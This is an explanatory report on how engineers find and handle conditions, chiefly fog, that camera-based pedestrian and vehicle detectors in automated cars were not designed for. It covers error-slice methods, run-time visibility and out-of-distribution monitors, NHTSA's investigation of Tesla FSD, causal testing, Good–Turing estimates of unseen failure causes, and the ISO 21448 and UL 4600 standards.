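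Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 12,000 images, for which three experts had defined 21 weak slices in object detection. On average, 73% of the ten best matches for each slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The system produced 102 descriptions, which covered 90% of the experts' slices. HiBug2 covered 71% and produced 3,666 combinations of tags for an engineer to read.

These figures provide little evidence about unknown conditions. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with the correct answers outside the experts' slices, so the test contains no weakness that the experts had overlooked. The method also relied mainly on the language model's general knowledge, since descriptions drawn from it scored 62% on their own, those from the data set 21%, and the two together 73%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generated descriptions may be incomplete.

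A good description can still help improve a detector. Zhang and colleagues retrained one with more emphasis on bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it to 28.6.

*HiBug2* and *GH-ESD* describe a network's errors without reference to its internal workings. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead uses concept bottleneck models, whose predictions depend directly on concepts people can understand, so a description of a weak slice can refer to something the network used. Most camera detectors are not concept bottleneck models, and a concept bottleneck model's own list of concepts could omit fog.

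Language models therefore solve much of the problem for familiar conditions. Fog is one of the first things a model would suggest if asked what makes pedestrians hard to see. Models are less likely to suggest a condition that people have rarely written about, such as an unusual interaction between a windscreen coating and a low sun. A clustering method might still group images affected by such a condition, because it doesn't need a word for what they share.

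### What would happen to fog density

A test set of 10,000 BDD100K images would contain only about ten with fog. At their usual settings, most of these methods ignore groups that small.

| Method | Smallest group | In a data set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 2% of the total weight | 200 |
| SliceLine, as Gannamaneni and colleagues used it | 1% of the data | 100 |
| HiBug2 | 10 images | 10 |

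Ten foggy images could make up at most 5% of a spotlight, so an engineer would probably notice something else. SliceLine would drop fog even if it were a listed feature, and lowering the minimum slice size would not be enough to keep it. If a detector missed 6% of pedestrians overall and every pedestrian in fog, the first term of the score would be about 15, but the penalty for such a small slice would be 50. HiBug2 might barely keep "fog", but not "fog at night".

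A team that wants to use these methods for fog therefore has to collect more foggy images. Suppose it adds 2,000 with visibilities from 50 to 600 m. Spotlight might find a group made up mostly of dense fog, since those images look alike and the model makes the most errors on them. Different engineers might call this group "fog", "grey mornings" or "low contrast", none of which includes a distance. DOMINO could suggest "fog" or "dense fog" if its set of phrases included them.

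A search with a yes-or-no fog label would miss the effect of fog density. If the team gave CLIP separate text descriptions for light and dense fog, the search might show that density matters, but not the visibility at which the detector starts to fail.

The score in *GH-ESD* measures a model's confidence that a description fits. It looks more promising because it is continuous, but it might be 0.99 at visibilities of both 100 m and 50 m. Such a test can also miss a real effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the test rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently with the score, although Bayzidi and colleagues found that distance does limit pedestrian detection. To turn any of these results into a limit in metres, the team would still need a visibility estimate for each foggy image.

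Grouping images can't reveal fog if the data contain none, and the test that Adee and colleagues used has the same limit. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that DOMINO found only slices present in its data set and missed errors caused by a change in conditions. Chen and colleagues try to get around this by having HiBug2 predict weak slices that the validation images don't contain. The accuracy of the image classifiers they tested fell by up to 64.6% on such slices. If HiBug2 predicted "pedestrian in dense fog", the team would still have to record or simulate that fog to check the prediction.

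## Can a vehicle notice a condition that its designers left out?

A vehicle can sometimes react to a condition that its designers left out if the condition makes camera images look unlike the training images. This is the job of a run-time monitor, which judges during driving whether the vehicle can still rely on its perception. The monitor has to produce a result within seconds, without the labels that show engineers what the detector missed when they search recordings for weak slices.

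Some monitors measure a listed condition. A visibility monitor, for example, estimates visibility and compares it with the limit in the ODD. Its alarm has a clear meaning, but only because somebody thought of fog and set a limit. Other monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those in the network's training data. They need no list of conditions, so they could raise an alarm about a condition nobody had considered.

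### Measuring visibility from a moving car

A camera can estimate visibility from how quickly an object's contrast grows as the car approaches it. Suppose the ODD requires a visibility of at least 100 m, and a dark tree trunk beside the road stands out against the fog. A simple monitor based on Koschmieder's law could work as follows:

1. Measure how much darker the trunk is than the fog behind it, first from 60 m away and then from 30 m. Here the differences are 26 and 65 brightness steps.
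2. Divide the near difference by the far one: 65/26 = 2.5.
3. Take the natural logarithm and divide by the distance driven between the two images: ln(2.5)/30 = 0.0305 per metre. This is the extinction coefficient β.
4. Calculate the visibility: ln(20)/0.0305 = 98 m.
5. Raise an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

The trunk's true colour cancels out in the second step. The car's wheel sensors can supply the distance driven, but both images need the same exposure or a correction for any difference.

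If noise lowered the far difference from 26 to 23, the estimate would fall to 87 m, and if noise raised it to 29, the estimate would rise to 111 m. Because such small errors affect the estimate this much, the threshold needn't equal the ODD limit. The table assumes that the estimates are right on average and that their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 m.

| Alarm threshold | Missed warnings at a true visibility of 90 m | False alarms at a true visibility of 120 m |
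|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20% | 5% |
| 110 m | 5% | 20% |
| 120 m | 0.6% | 50% |

Better measurements reduce both kinds of error. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the standard deviation, and a threshold of 105 m would then give 0.6% missed warnings and 0.6% false alarms. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all four estimates share, such as a wrong value for the brightness of the fog.

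This method also measures only the air between the two camera positions, so it would miss a denser fog bank farther ahead. At night it needs a different model of the light.

### Looking for unfamiliar images

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, propose monitors that compare each new image with the training data. They worked with segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One of their methods has five steps:

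1. Run every training image through the network's encoder, the part that converts an image into many grids of numbers, called channels.
2. Average each channel over the whole image, so that each image becomes a single list of averages, and store the lists.
3. Calculate the same list, Z′, for a new image.
4. Find the 50th most similar training image, Z₍₅₀₎, and calculate the score s = −‖Z′ − Z₍₅₀₎‖², the squared distance between the two lists with a minus sign.
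5. Flag the image as out-of-distribution if the score is below a threshold λ.

In a toy encoder with only two channels, a new image has averages of 0.34 and 0.52, and its 50th neighbour has averages of 0.40 and 0.60. The score is −(0.06² + 0.08²) = −0.01. If λ is −0.02, the image passes. A foggy image with averages of 0.25 and 0.40 and the same 50th neighbour would score about −0.06, so the monitor would flag it. Raising λ towards zero would catch more foggy images but also flag more ordinary ones.

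With the 50th neighbour, a handful of foggy training images won't make fog look familiar. Fifty similar ones could, even if that were too few for the network to learn to find pedestrians in fog.

Averaging over the whole image can also hide changes in small areas. Thin fog mainly changes the distant parts of a scene, which may fill only a small area. In another test, Schmidt and colleagues covered parts of images with white boxes to imitate a sensor fault. The monitor didn't reliably detect boxes that covered less than 0.7% of the image, and a pedestrian 40 m away typically covers much less than that.

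They also tried a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the training data as overlapping clusters of points and flags images that fall where the points are sparse. It performed almost the same as the neighbour method. A simpler monitor, which averaged the network's uncertainty over all pixels, did badly. On ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night, it was worse than guessing, because the networks tended to be less uncertain about these images than about familiar ones.

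### How well the monitors recognised fog

Schmidt and colleagues trained the networks on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs without bad weather, and tested whether the monitors could distinguish its images from those in other data sets. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

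The mixture model's AUROC of 99.9% on ACDC may reflect the change of country and camera from Cityscapes as much as the bad weather. The model also reached 99.9% on A2D2, which Schmidt and colleagues included as an example of a minor change of domain. Foggy Cityscapes is a better test because it uses the same city scenes and camera as Cityscapes and adds only computed fog. On that data set, the AUROC fell to 84.5%.

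The result depended heavily on fog density. In this table, the false-alarm rate is the share of clear images that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the foggy ones. The last two columns give the accuracy of two segmentation networks, P2F and U3HS, as the average overlap between the regions they predict and the correct ones.

| Visibility | AUROC | False-alarm rate | P2F accuracy | U3HS accuracy |
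|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 68% | 84% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 300 m | 87% | 45% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 7% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Even the 7% false-alarm rate could annoy a driver. If 1% of a car's images showed fog with a visibility of 150 m, the monitor would correctly flag nine or ten out of every 1,000 images and wrongly flag about 69. Requiring several flagged images in a row would remove some of these false alarms, but consecutive images look alike, so the errors often come in runs.

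Schmidt and colleagues argue that the monitor's poor results in thin fog matter less because thin fog hardly harms the networks. They report strong correlations between the monitor's performance and the networks' accuracy, but these rest on only three fog densities. Average overlap is also a lenient measure, since a distant pedestrian covers few pixels. In an earlier benchmark, however, an object detector lost 17% of its clear-air score at a visibility of 600 m.

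Their second experiment also casts doubt on the argument. They added fog to Lost and Found, a data set of unexpected obstacles on the road, and tested how well the two networks detected them. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| Visibility | U3HS obstacle score | P2F obstacle score | Fog monitor's AUROC | Fog monitor's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 55.8 | 66.6 | – | – |
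| 600 m | 51.7 | 67.6 | 60.5% | 92% |
| 300 m | 49.6 | 68.2 | 70.3% | 85% |
| 150 m | 50.1 | 69.6 | 88.2% | 48% |

Most of U3HS's decline occurred in the thinnest fog, where the monitor was only slightly better than guessing. This is clearer from U3HS's false positives. With the threshold set to find 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly marked 26% of the other pixels in clear air and 45% at a visibility of 600 m, with no further increase in denser fog. P2F's obstacle score rose slightly as the fog thickened. An alarm at 150 m would therefore have come too late for U3HS and been unnecessary for P2F, at least for finding these obstacles.

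### Unfamiliar images and missed people

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an image is, but a detector can also fail on ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether such scores predict when YOLOv8 will miss a person, using 2,693 everyday photographs of people from the COCO data set. They counted an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it.

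Three out-of-distribution methods did little better than guessing, with AUROCs from 52.5% to 54.3%, the highest from another nearest-neighbour method. This makes sense because people in ordinary photographs are often small or partly hidden, which makes them hard to detect without making the image unusual.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor reached 92.9%. It compares YOLOv8's internal description of an image with one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. They trained it on images in which YOLOv8 either found everyone or missed someone. The monitor converts both descriptions into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. A large angle predicts a miss. They set the threshold so that 5% of safe images would cause a false alarm, then kept it unchanged for unfamiliar kinds of images, including rain, snow and fog.

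The table shows the share of people whom YOLOv8 found in the images that each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| DINO alone, trained on failures | 69.1% | 65.2% |
| YOLOv8 and DINO combined | 84.5% | 71.4% |

In ordinary photographs, the combined monitor cut the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather it cut the share only from 33.9% to 28.6%, so most of the misses remained in images it had accepted. The monitor based on DINO alone was slightly worse in bad weather than no monitor. Learning from past failures evidently helps most when new failures resemble them, which is a drawback for catching conditions that nobody anticipated.

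Out-of-distribution methods did better when the images were very unusual. The nearest-neighbour method's AUROC rose to 68.9% across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and sketches, but was still below the combined monitor's 80.3%. On sketches alone, the out-of-distribution methods ViM and nearest neighbours left a higher share of people detected than the combined monitor did.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because their monitor received examples of failures and the out-of-distribution methods did not. Their monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, which may take too long in a moving car. They suggest checking only some of the frames.

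Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a condition stops being a corner case once it is common in the training data. If a team adds thousands of foggy images, the out-of-distribution alarm may stop, but the detector may still miss pedestrians almost completely hidden by fog.

### When fog thickens gradually

A monitor that compares each image with those from the previous few seconds could miss fog that thickens slowly. If visibility falls steadily from 600 m to 150 m over five minutes, for example, it changes by only 1.5 m each second. Comparing images with a fixed training set avoids this problem, but the team still has to choose one threshold for all fog densities. The false-alarm rates in the tables above each assume a threshold chosen for that density, which a car on the road would not have.

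If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and its detector needs 20% of an object's contrast, it can stop in time only while visibility is at least about 196 m. If the monitor first raised an alarm when visibility had fallen to 150 m, the car would already have been driving too fast for about 30 seconds, or 850 m. A more sensitive threshold would warn earlier but cause more false alarms in clear air.

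A visibility monitor handles this case better because it produces a distance, so the car can slow down gradually. It would not help with a condition such as a failing windscreen coating. The two approaches therefore complement each other, but neither can warn of an omitted condition that harms the detector without making its images look unusual or resemble earlier failures.

A monitor also has to warn before the detector loses an object. A driver who takes five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over would travel 139 m at 100 km/h. If visibility is 100 m, a warning that comes only when the detector loses the car ahead is too late.

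### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

An investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system, centres on late warnings. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened the investigation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), Tesla vehicles had crashed four times with FSD engaged after driving into glare, fog, dust or something else that made it hard to see. One crash killed a pedestrian.

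In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA wrote that drivers in these crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. A driver can't easily make that choice in fog without knowing how dense the fog must be before the cameras stop working well.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and the number of vehicles under investigation had risen to about 3.2 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six more recent incidents that may be related. In 2024 the alleged defect was FSD's failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. By 2026 NHTSA had narrowed it to a failure of the "degradation detection system", the run-time monitor that should detect when the cameras can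 no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

Tesla developed this monitor in mid-2021, when it began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

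NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated monitor. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labels that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all such crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A missing label can therefore hide a hazard after release, as it can in test data. The nine crashes also don't give a failure rate, because NHTSA's summaries don't include how far cars drove with FSD in poor visibility or how often the monitor gave a timely warning. The summaries also don't include how many of the nine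 crashes happened in fog rather than glare or dust.

### NHTSA's questions about fog density

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for much of this missing information. One request covers FSD's performance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, including the greatest distances at which it can detect and classify objects and how accurately it measures their relative speed. For conditions that vary in severity, Tesla must state the values, such as visibility range or fog density, for which it has results. With those figures, an engineer could compare FSD's detection distance with a car's stopping distance at each visibility range. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to change and why.

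Another request is for the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Tesla can answer this for conditions it has tested, but its answer would also omit any condition it is unaware of.

NHTSA also wants to know how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or dust for two versions of the monitor, along with each version's thresholds and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed warnings. It asks whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility caused more missed detections. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because even a timely alarm is of little use if the driver doesn't notice it.

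Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Tesla that its manuals also tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla said in April 2025, according to NHTSA, that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, but this claim does not cover fog.

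Some of Tesla's public statements are much less cautious than its manuals. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight with "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Neither statement gives a minimum visibility.

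Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes and on reducing false alarms. The answer about fog density was still due on 12 August.

The public may never see the figures. Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use details of how FSD works in reduced visibility. It later requested confidentiality for an entire follow-up response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

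## How is a suspected feature confirmed, and when can the search stop?

A team that suspects fog makes a detector miss pedestrians can test this by changing only the fog in a scene. If the detector then misses more pedestrians, that kind of fog causes misses. No such experiment can show that fog was the last condition missing from the team's list. The team can only estimate how often new causes of failure will turn up and decide whether it can accept that rate.

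### Changing only the fog

Suppose a team takes clear images of 200 pedestrians, adds fog with a visibility of 100 m to a copy of each, and runs the detector on both versions.

| | Found in fog | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Found in clear air | 150 | 30 |
| Missed in clear air | 4 | 16 |

For 166 pedestrians the result is the same in both versions, so the evidence comes from the other 34. If fog made no difference, about 17 of them would change in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

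statistic = (30 − 4)² / (30 + 4) = 26² / 34 ≈ 19.9

If fog had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and reach a value this high in fewer than one in 100,000. The miss rate rises from 10% to 23%, an increase of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 18). Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the team had photographed two separate groups of 200 people and found the same miss rates, the statistic would have been only 12.3.

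This test confirms fog as a feature but does not confirm fog density. To confirm density, the team has to repeat the test at several visibilities, which FogDrive's matched scenes make possible for vehicles. Schmidt and colleagues have released Foggy Lost and Found with a benchmark, so other teams can make the same comparison for road obstacles.

The result also applies only to the fog the team added. To check it in real fog, the team could photograph the same dummies from a parked car on a clear morning and a foggy one, although the daylight would also differ.

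### Matching existing recordings

Road recordings rarely come in pairs, but an analyst can build approximate ones. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, compare two slices of the data this way:

1. For each object in the smaller slice, find the object in the larger slice that is most similar in the other recorded features.
2. Discard pairs that are still too different.
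3. Average the difference in the network's performance over the remaining pairs.
4. Compare the result with the plain difference between the averages of the two slices.

If the plain difference is large and the matched one is close to zero, the feature that separates the slices probably isn't the cause.

The test used 24,424 simulated pedestrians from CARLA, each copied from one of a limited set of digital figures. The network marked the pixels belonging to each pedestrian, and its score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the marked area overlapped the correct one. Pedestrians copied from figures 9 and 23 had the lowest scores.

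| Comparison | Plain gap | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 9 behind figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Figure 9 behind figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| Figure 23 behind figure 4 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 23 behind figure 26 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Figure 9 evidently did badly because of the situations in which it appeared, so training on more images of it would achieve little. Figure 23's gap remained, so the figure itself is the likely cause. Copies of figure 4 that matched a copy of figure 9 scored 0.41 on average, while the unmatched copies scored 0.60. An analyst can look for the real cause of figure 9's poor results in the differences between these two groups.

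In the earlier example, a detector missed more pedestrians at dawn than at midday only because all the fog occurred at dawn. Matching can separate the effect of fog from that of dawn only if the data have a fog label. With the label, pedestrians in clear air at dawn are matched with those in clear air at midday, and the miss rate is 2% for both. Pedestrians in fog have no match, and their miss rate is 30%. Without the label, the analyst would match pedestrians in fog at dawn with those in clear air at midday, and dawn would still look like the cause.

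Gannamaneni and colleagues also left out pedestrians whom the network had missed completely, and a study of fog would have to include those.

### From a missed object to harder braking

A detection error matters most when it makes the traffic situation more dangerous. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, a collaboration led from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore measure the effect of a condition on a criticality metric, a number that describes how dangerous a situation is:

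average causal effect = E(metric | do(condition present)) − E(metric | do(condition absent))

E is an average, and "do" means the experimenter imposes the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. An analyst can estimate the same quantity from recorded data by adjusting for common causes, if the causal diagram is right and the data include enough of those causes.

*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) applied this to 900 simulated runs in CARLA. A car with a front camera and the YOLOv4 detector approached a junction, where a cyclist turned left without giving way. The metric was the braking the car would need to avoid a collision.

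| Condition | Change in required braking |
|---|---|
| Low instead of high light | +0.85 m/s² (28%) |
| A fixed object blocking the view | +2.01 m/s² (82%) |
| Heavy instead of light rain | −0.03 m/s² (1%) |

Neurohr explains that CARLA did not implement the effect of rain, and concludes that "the simulation fails regarding precipitation", not that rain is harmless. Neurohr names fog as a possible triggering condition but gives no result for it. A team that tests fog in a simulator should first check that the fog setting changes the camera images, or it could mistake a gap in the software for evidence that fog is harmless.

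### Remedies for a confirmed weakness

A confirmed cause doesn't always require a change. ISO (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, has developers judge whether a triggering event is acceptable before they modify the system. If dense fog is not acceptable, the team has four main options.

| Remedy | Example for fog | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in the ODD | No automated driving below a visibility of 150 m | The vehicle has to recognise the limit and stop or hand over safely |
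| Lower speed | At most 86 km/h at a visibility of 150 m | A slow car on a motorway may be hit from behind |
| New training data | Foggy images with measured visibility | Training can't restore detail that the image has lost |
| Further sensors | Radar alongside the cameras | Both sensors may miss the same object |

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, would start with prevention, which includes restricting the ODD, because it removes the need for further measures. They recommend redundant sensors for unforeseen situations, but doubt that redundancy does much against true unknown unknowns, since designers can't build in knowledge they lack. They prefer field observation for these unknowns.

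A single limit can be stricter than necessary. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise an AI driving planner tolerates and found one overall limit too cautious for four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario, combined with a cap on the share of severe failures. Visibility limits could work the same way. With the 20% contrast threshold and the braking used in earlier examples, a car needs 196 m of visibility at 100 km/h but only about 28 m at 30 km/h.

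After retraining, a detector needs a new test that includes clear air, where training on dense fog can make it perform worse. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, warns that retraining sometimes fails altogether. He cites a news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

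### Cameras alone, or more sensors?

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone. Elon Musk has defended this by arguing that people drive with their eyes, and that a car with several kinds of sensor needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Cameras are also cheap, and a simpler system has fewer parts that can fail.

The comparison with human drivers holds in fog only if the car also notices the fog and slows down, as a careful driver would. NHTSA's investigation concerns whether Tesla's software notices in time. When radar and camera disagree, false radar echoes can cause needless braking, but an echo from a place where the camera shows only fog is also a good reason to slow down.

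According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which complement one another in bad weather, and an automatic system with heating elements keeps the sensors clean. Waymo tests the cars on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, then sets guidelines for when they may operate in local conditions. It describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a whiteout, and a team should treat fog the same way. The post is mainly about snow. It says the cars already handle fog but gives no minimum visibility or detection distance.

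Adding sensors also has limits. Zendel and colleagues found that particles in the air can degrade lidar as well as cameras. In FogDrive, radar added little to detection. Still, fog barely affects radar, and no camera can recover contrast that has fallen below its noise. Adding radar therefore seems worthwhile for a car that must drive through dense fog at more than a crawl. A camera-only car could be just as safe if it measured visibility reliably and slowed down or stopped when necessary, but it would be less useful on foggy days.

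### Estimating what remains unseen

Suppose a team has recorded 200 failures and found a cause for each. Some causes, such as glare, occurred many times, but 12 occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses these 12 to predict how often the next failure will have a cause that the team has never seen:

chance of a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / failures = 12 / 200 = 6%

This works because, if the 200 failures had arrived in a random order, the last one would have had a new cause only if it was one of the 12, and the chance of that is 12 in 200. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the idea at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

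The 6% is a share of failures, so the team also needs the failure rate to work out how often new causes will appear. If the 200 failures occurred over 2 million km, the team can expect a failure with a new cause about once every 167,000 km (2 million km divided by 12, which is 6% of 200). This distance is the better figure to track because fixing the common causes makes failures rarer and raises the share with new causes, even though new causes turn up no more often than before.

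Two hundred failures give only a rough estimate of the share of failures that come from causes not yet seen. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which for n = 200 corresponds to an error of about 5.5 percentage points. More data reduce that error, but the estimate can still be wrong by a large factor when the true share is small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator avoids this without assumptions about how common the different causes are.

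In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from unseen conditions to those with too few examples. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions, not on driving. When they divided conditions finely, about 95% of cases fell into categories with fewer than five examples.

Work on automated driving has used methods closely related to the Good–Turing estimate. AIT's *Scenario-Representativeness Checking* describes how to estimate the probability that a random piece of real driving data fits a catalogue of scenarios, and the remaining probability is the share of driving data that the catalogue doesn't cover. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), the final report of a German reliability consultancy on a joint research project, instead fits the Crow-AMSAA model to the times at which new scenarios appear during test drives. In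 this model, the expected number of discoveries after t hours is λtᵝ.

Suppose a team has found 40 new scenarios after 1,000 hours and 60 in total after 3,000. Then β = ln(60/40)/ln(3) = 0.37, and the current rate is 0.37 × 60/3,000 per hour, or one new scenario every 135 hours. The simple average of one every 50 hours would overstate the current rate, because discoveries have slowed.

### Objections to these estimates

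All these estimates assume that future driving resembles past driving. If a team collects its 200 failures in a dry summer and the cars then drive through a foggy autumn, 6% may be far too low. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes tracking how often surprises arise and notes that an increase can mean either the system has become worse or the world has changed. A low rate of surprises is also reassuring only if people investigate near misses and odd but harmless behaviour.

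The estimate also depends on how people classify causes. If three of the 12 single causes are "fog at night", "fog with spray" and "fog on a bend", and an analyst merges them into an existing "fog" category, the estimate falls from 6% to 4.5% (9/200). If another analyst splits 20 fog failures into 20 separate causes, it rises from 6% to 16% (32/200).

Official records don't settle such disputes. Only 4% of California's reports for 2022 and 2023 on test cars leaving automated mode gave distinct descriptions of what happened, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reports that ISO 21448 does not define "hazardous behavior", although other central terms depend on it.

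Misclassification is especially serious for omitted features, because Good–Turing can't reveal a condition whose failures the team has already attributed to another cause. If a team has blamed 15 fog failures on dawn, for example, those failures count as a familiar cause and contribute nothing to the estimate.

Koopman objects that rare hazards may be so numerous that their combined risk stays high. Suppose there are 10,000 hazards, each causing one failure in 100 million km. Together they cause one every 10,000 km. In a million km of testing, a team would see about 100 failures, nearly all with different causes. Fixing all 100 would lower the failure rate by only 1%. The Good–Turing estimate would be close to 100%, so the team would at least know that most of the hazards were still unfound, but finding them through more testing would be far too slow.

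Good–Turing also ignores severity, so a fatal combination of conditions counts no more than a harmless one. Test data may not include the fatal combination at all, just as a million lottery tickets, in Koopman's comparison, are unlikely to include a top prize. Koopman concludes that developers can't catch every such case and should ask whether they have caught enough to accept the remaining risk. In the meantime, companies rely on remote staff to help cars in unfamiliar situations, which works only if the car detects that it needs help.

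Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, find no accepted rule for when to stop testing. Complete coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, and models such as Crow-AMSAA, which extrapolate from a falling failure rate, can occasionally be seriously wrong. The number of faults fixed is also a poor guide. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

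### What the standards require

ISO 21448 sets no universal stopping point. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Developers must also consider whether conditions occur together. If dense fog covers 1% of driving and children cross the road in 5%, multiplying the two gives 0.05% for both together, but the true figure could be much higher if fog is most common when children walk to school.

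Before release, the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The developer still has to set and justify a limit, such as no more than one failure with a new cause per million kilometres. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are many rare hazards, finding enough unknown scenarios to be highly confident may cost more than any company can afford.

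UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't set a number of test miles. After release, the maker has to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

ISO 21448 also requires monitoring during operation. For fog, a maker might claim that its detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians within stopping distance when visibility is above 150 m. To check this, the fleet would have to record visibility along with each suspected miss, and somebody would have to review the recordings, since the detector's own output doesn't show which pedestrians it missed. If the miss rate between 150 and 200 m were 3%, the maker would have to lower the speed, raise the visibility limit or improve the system, and then test the claim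 again.
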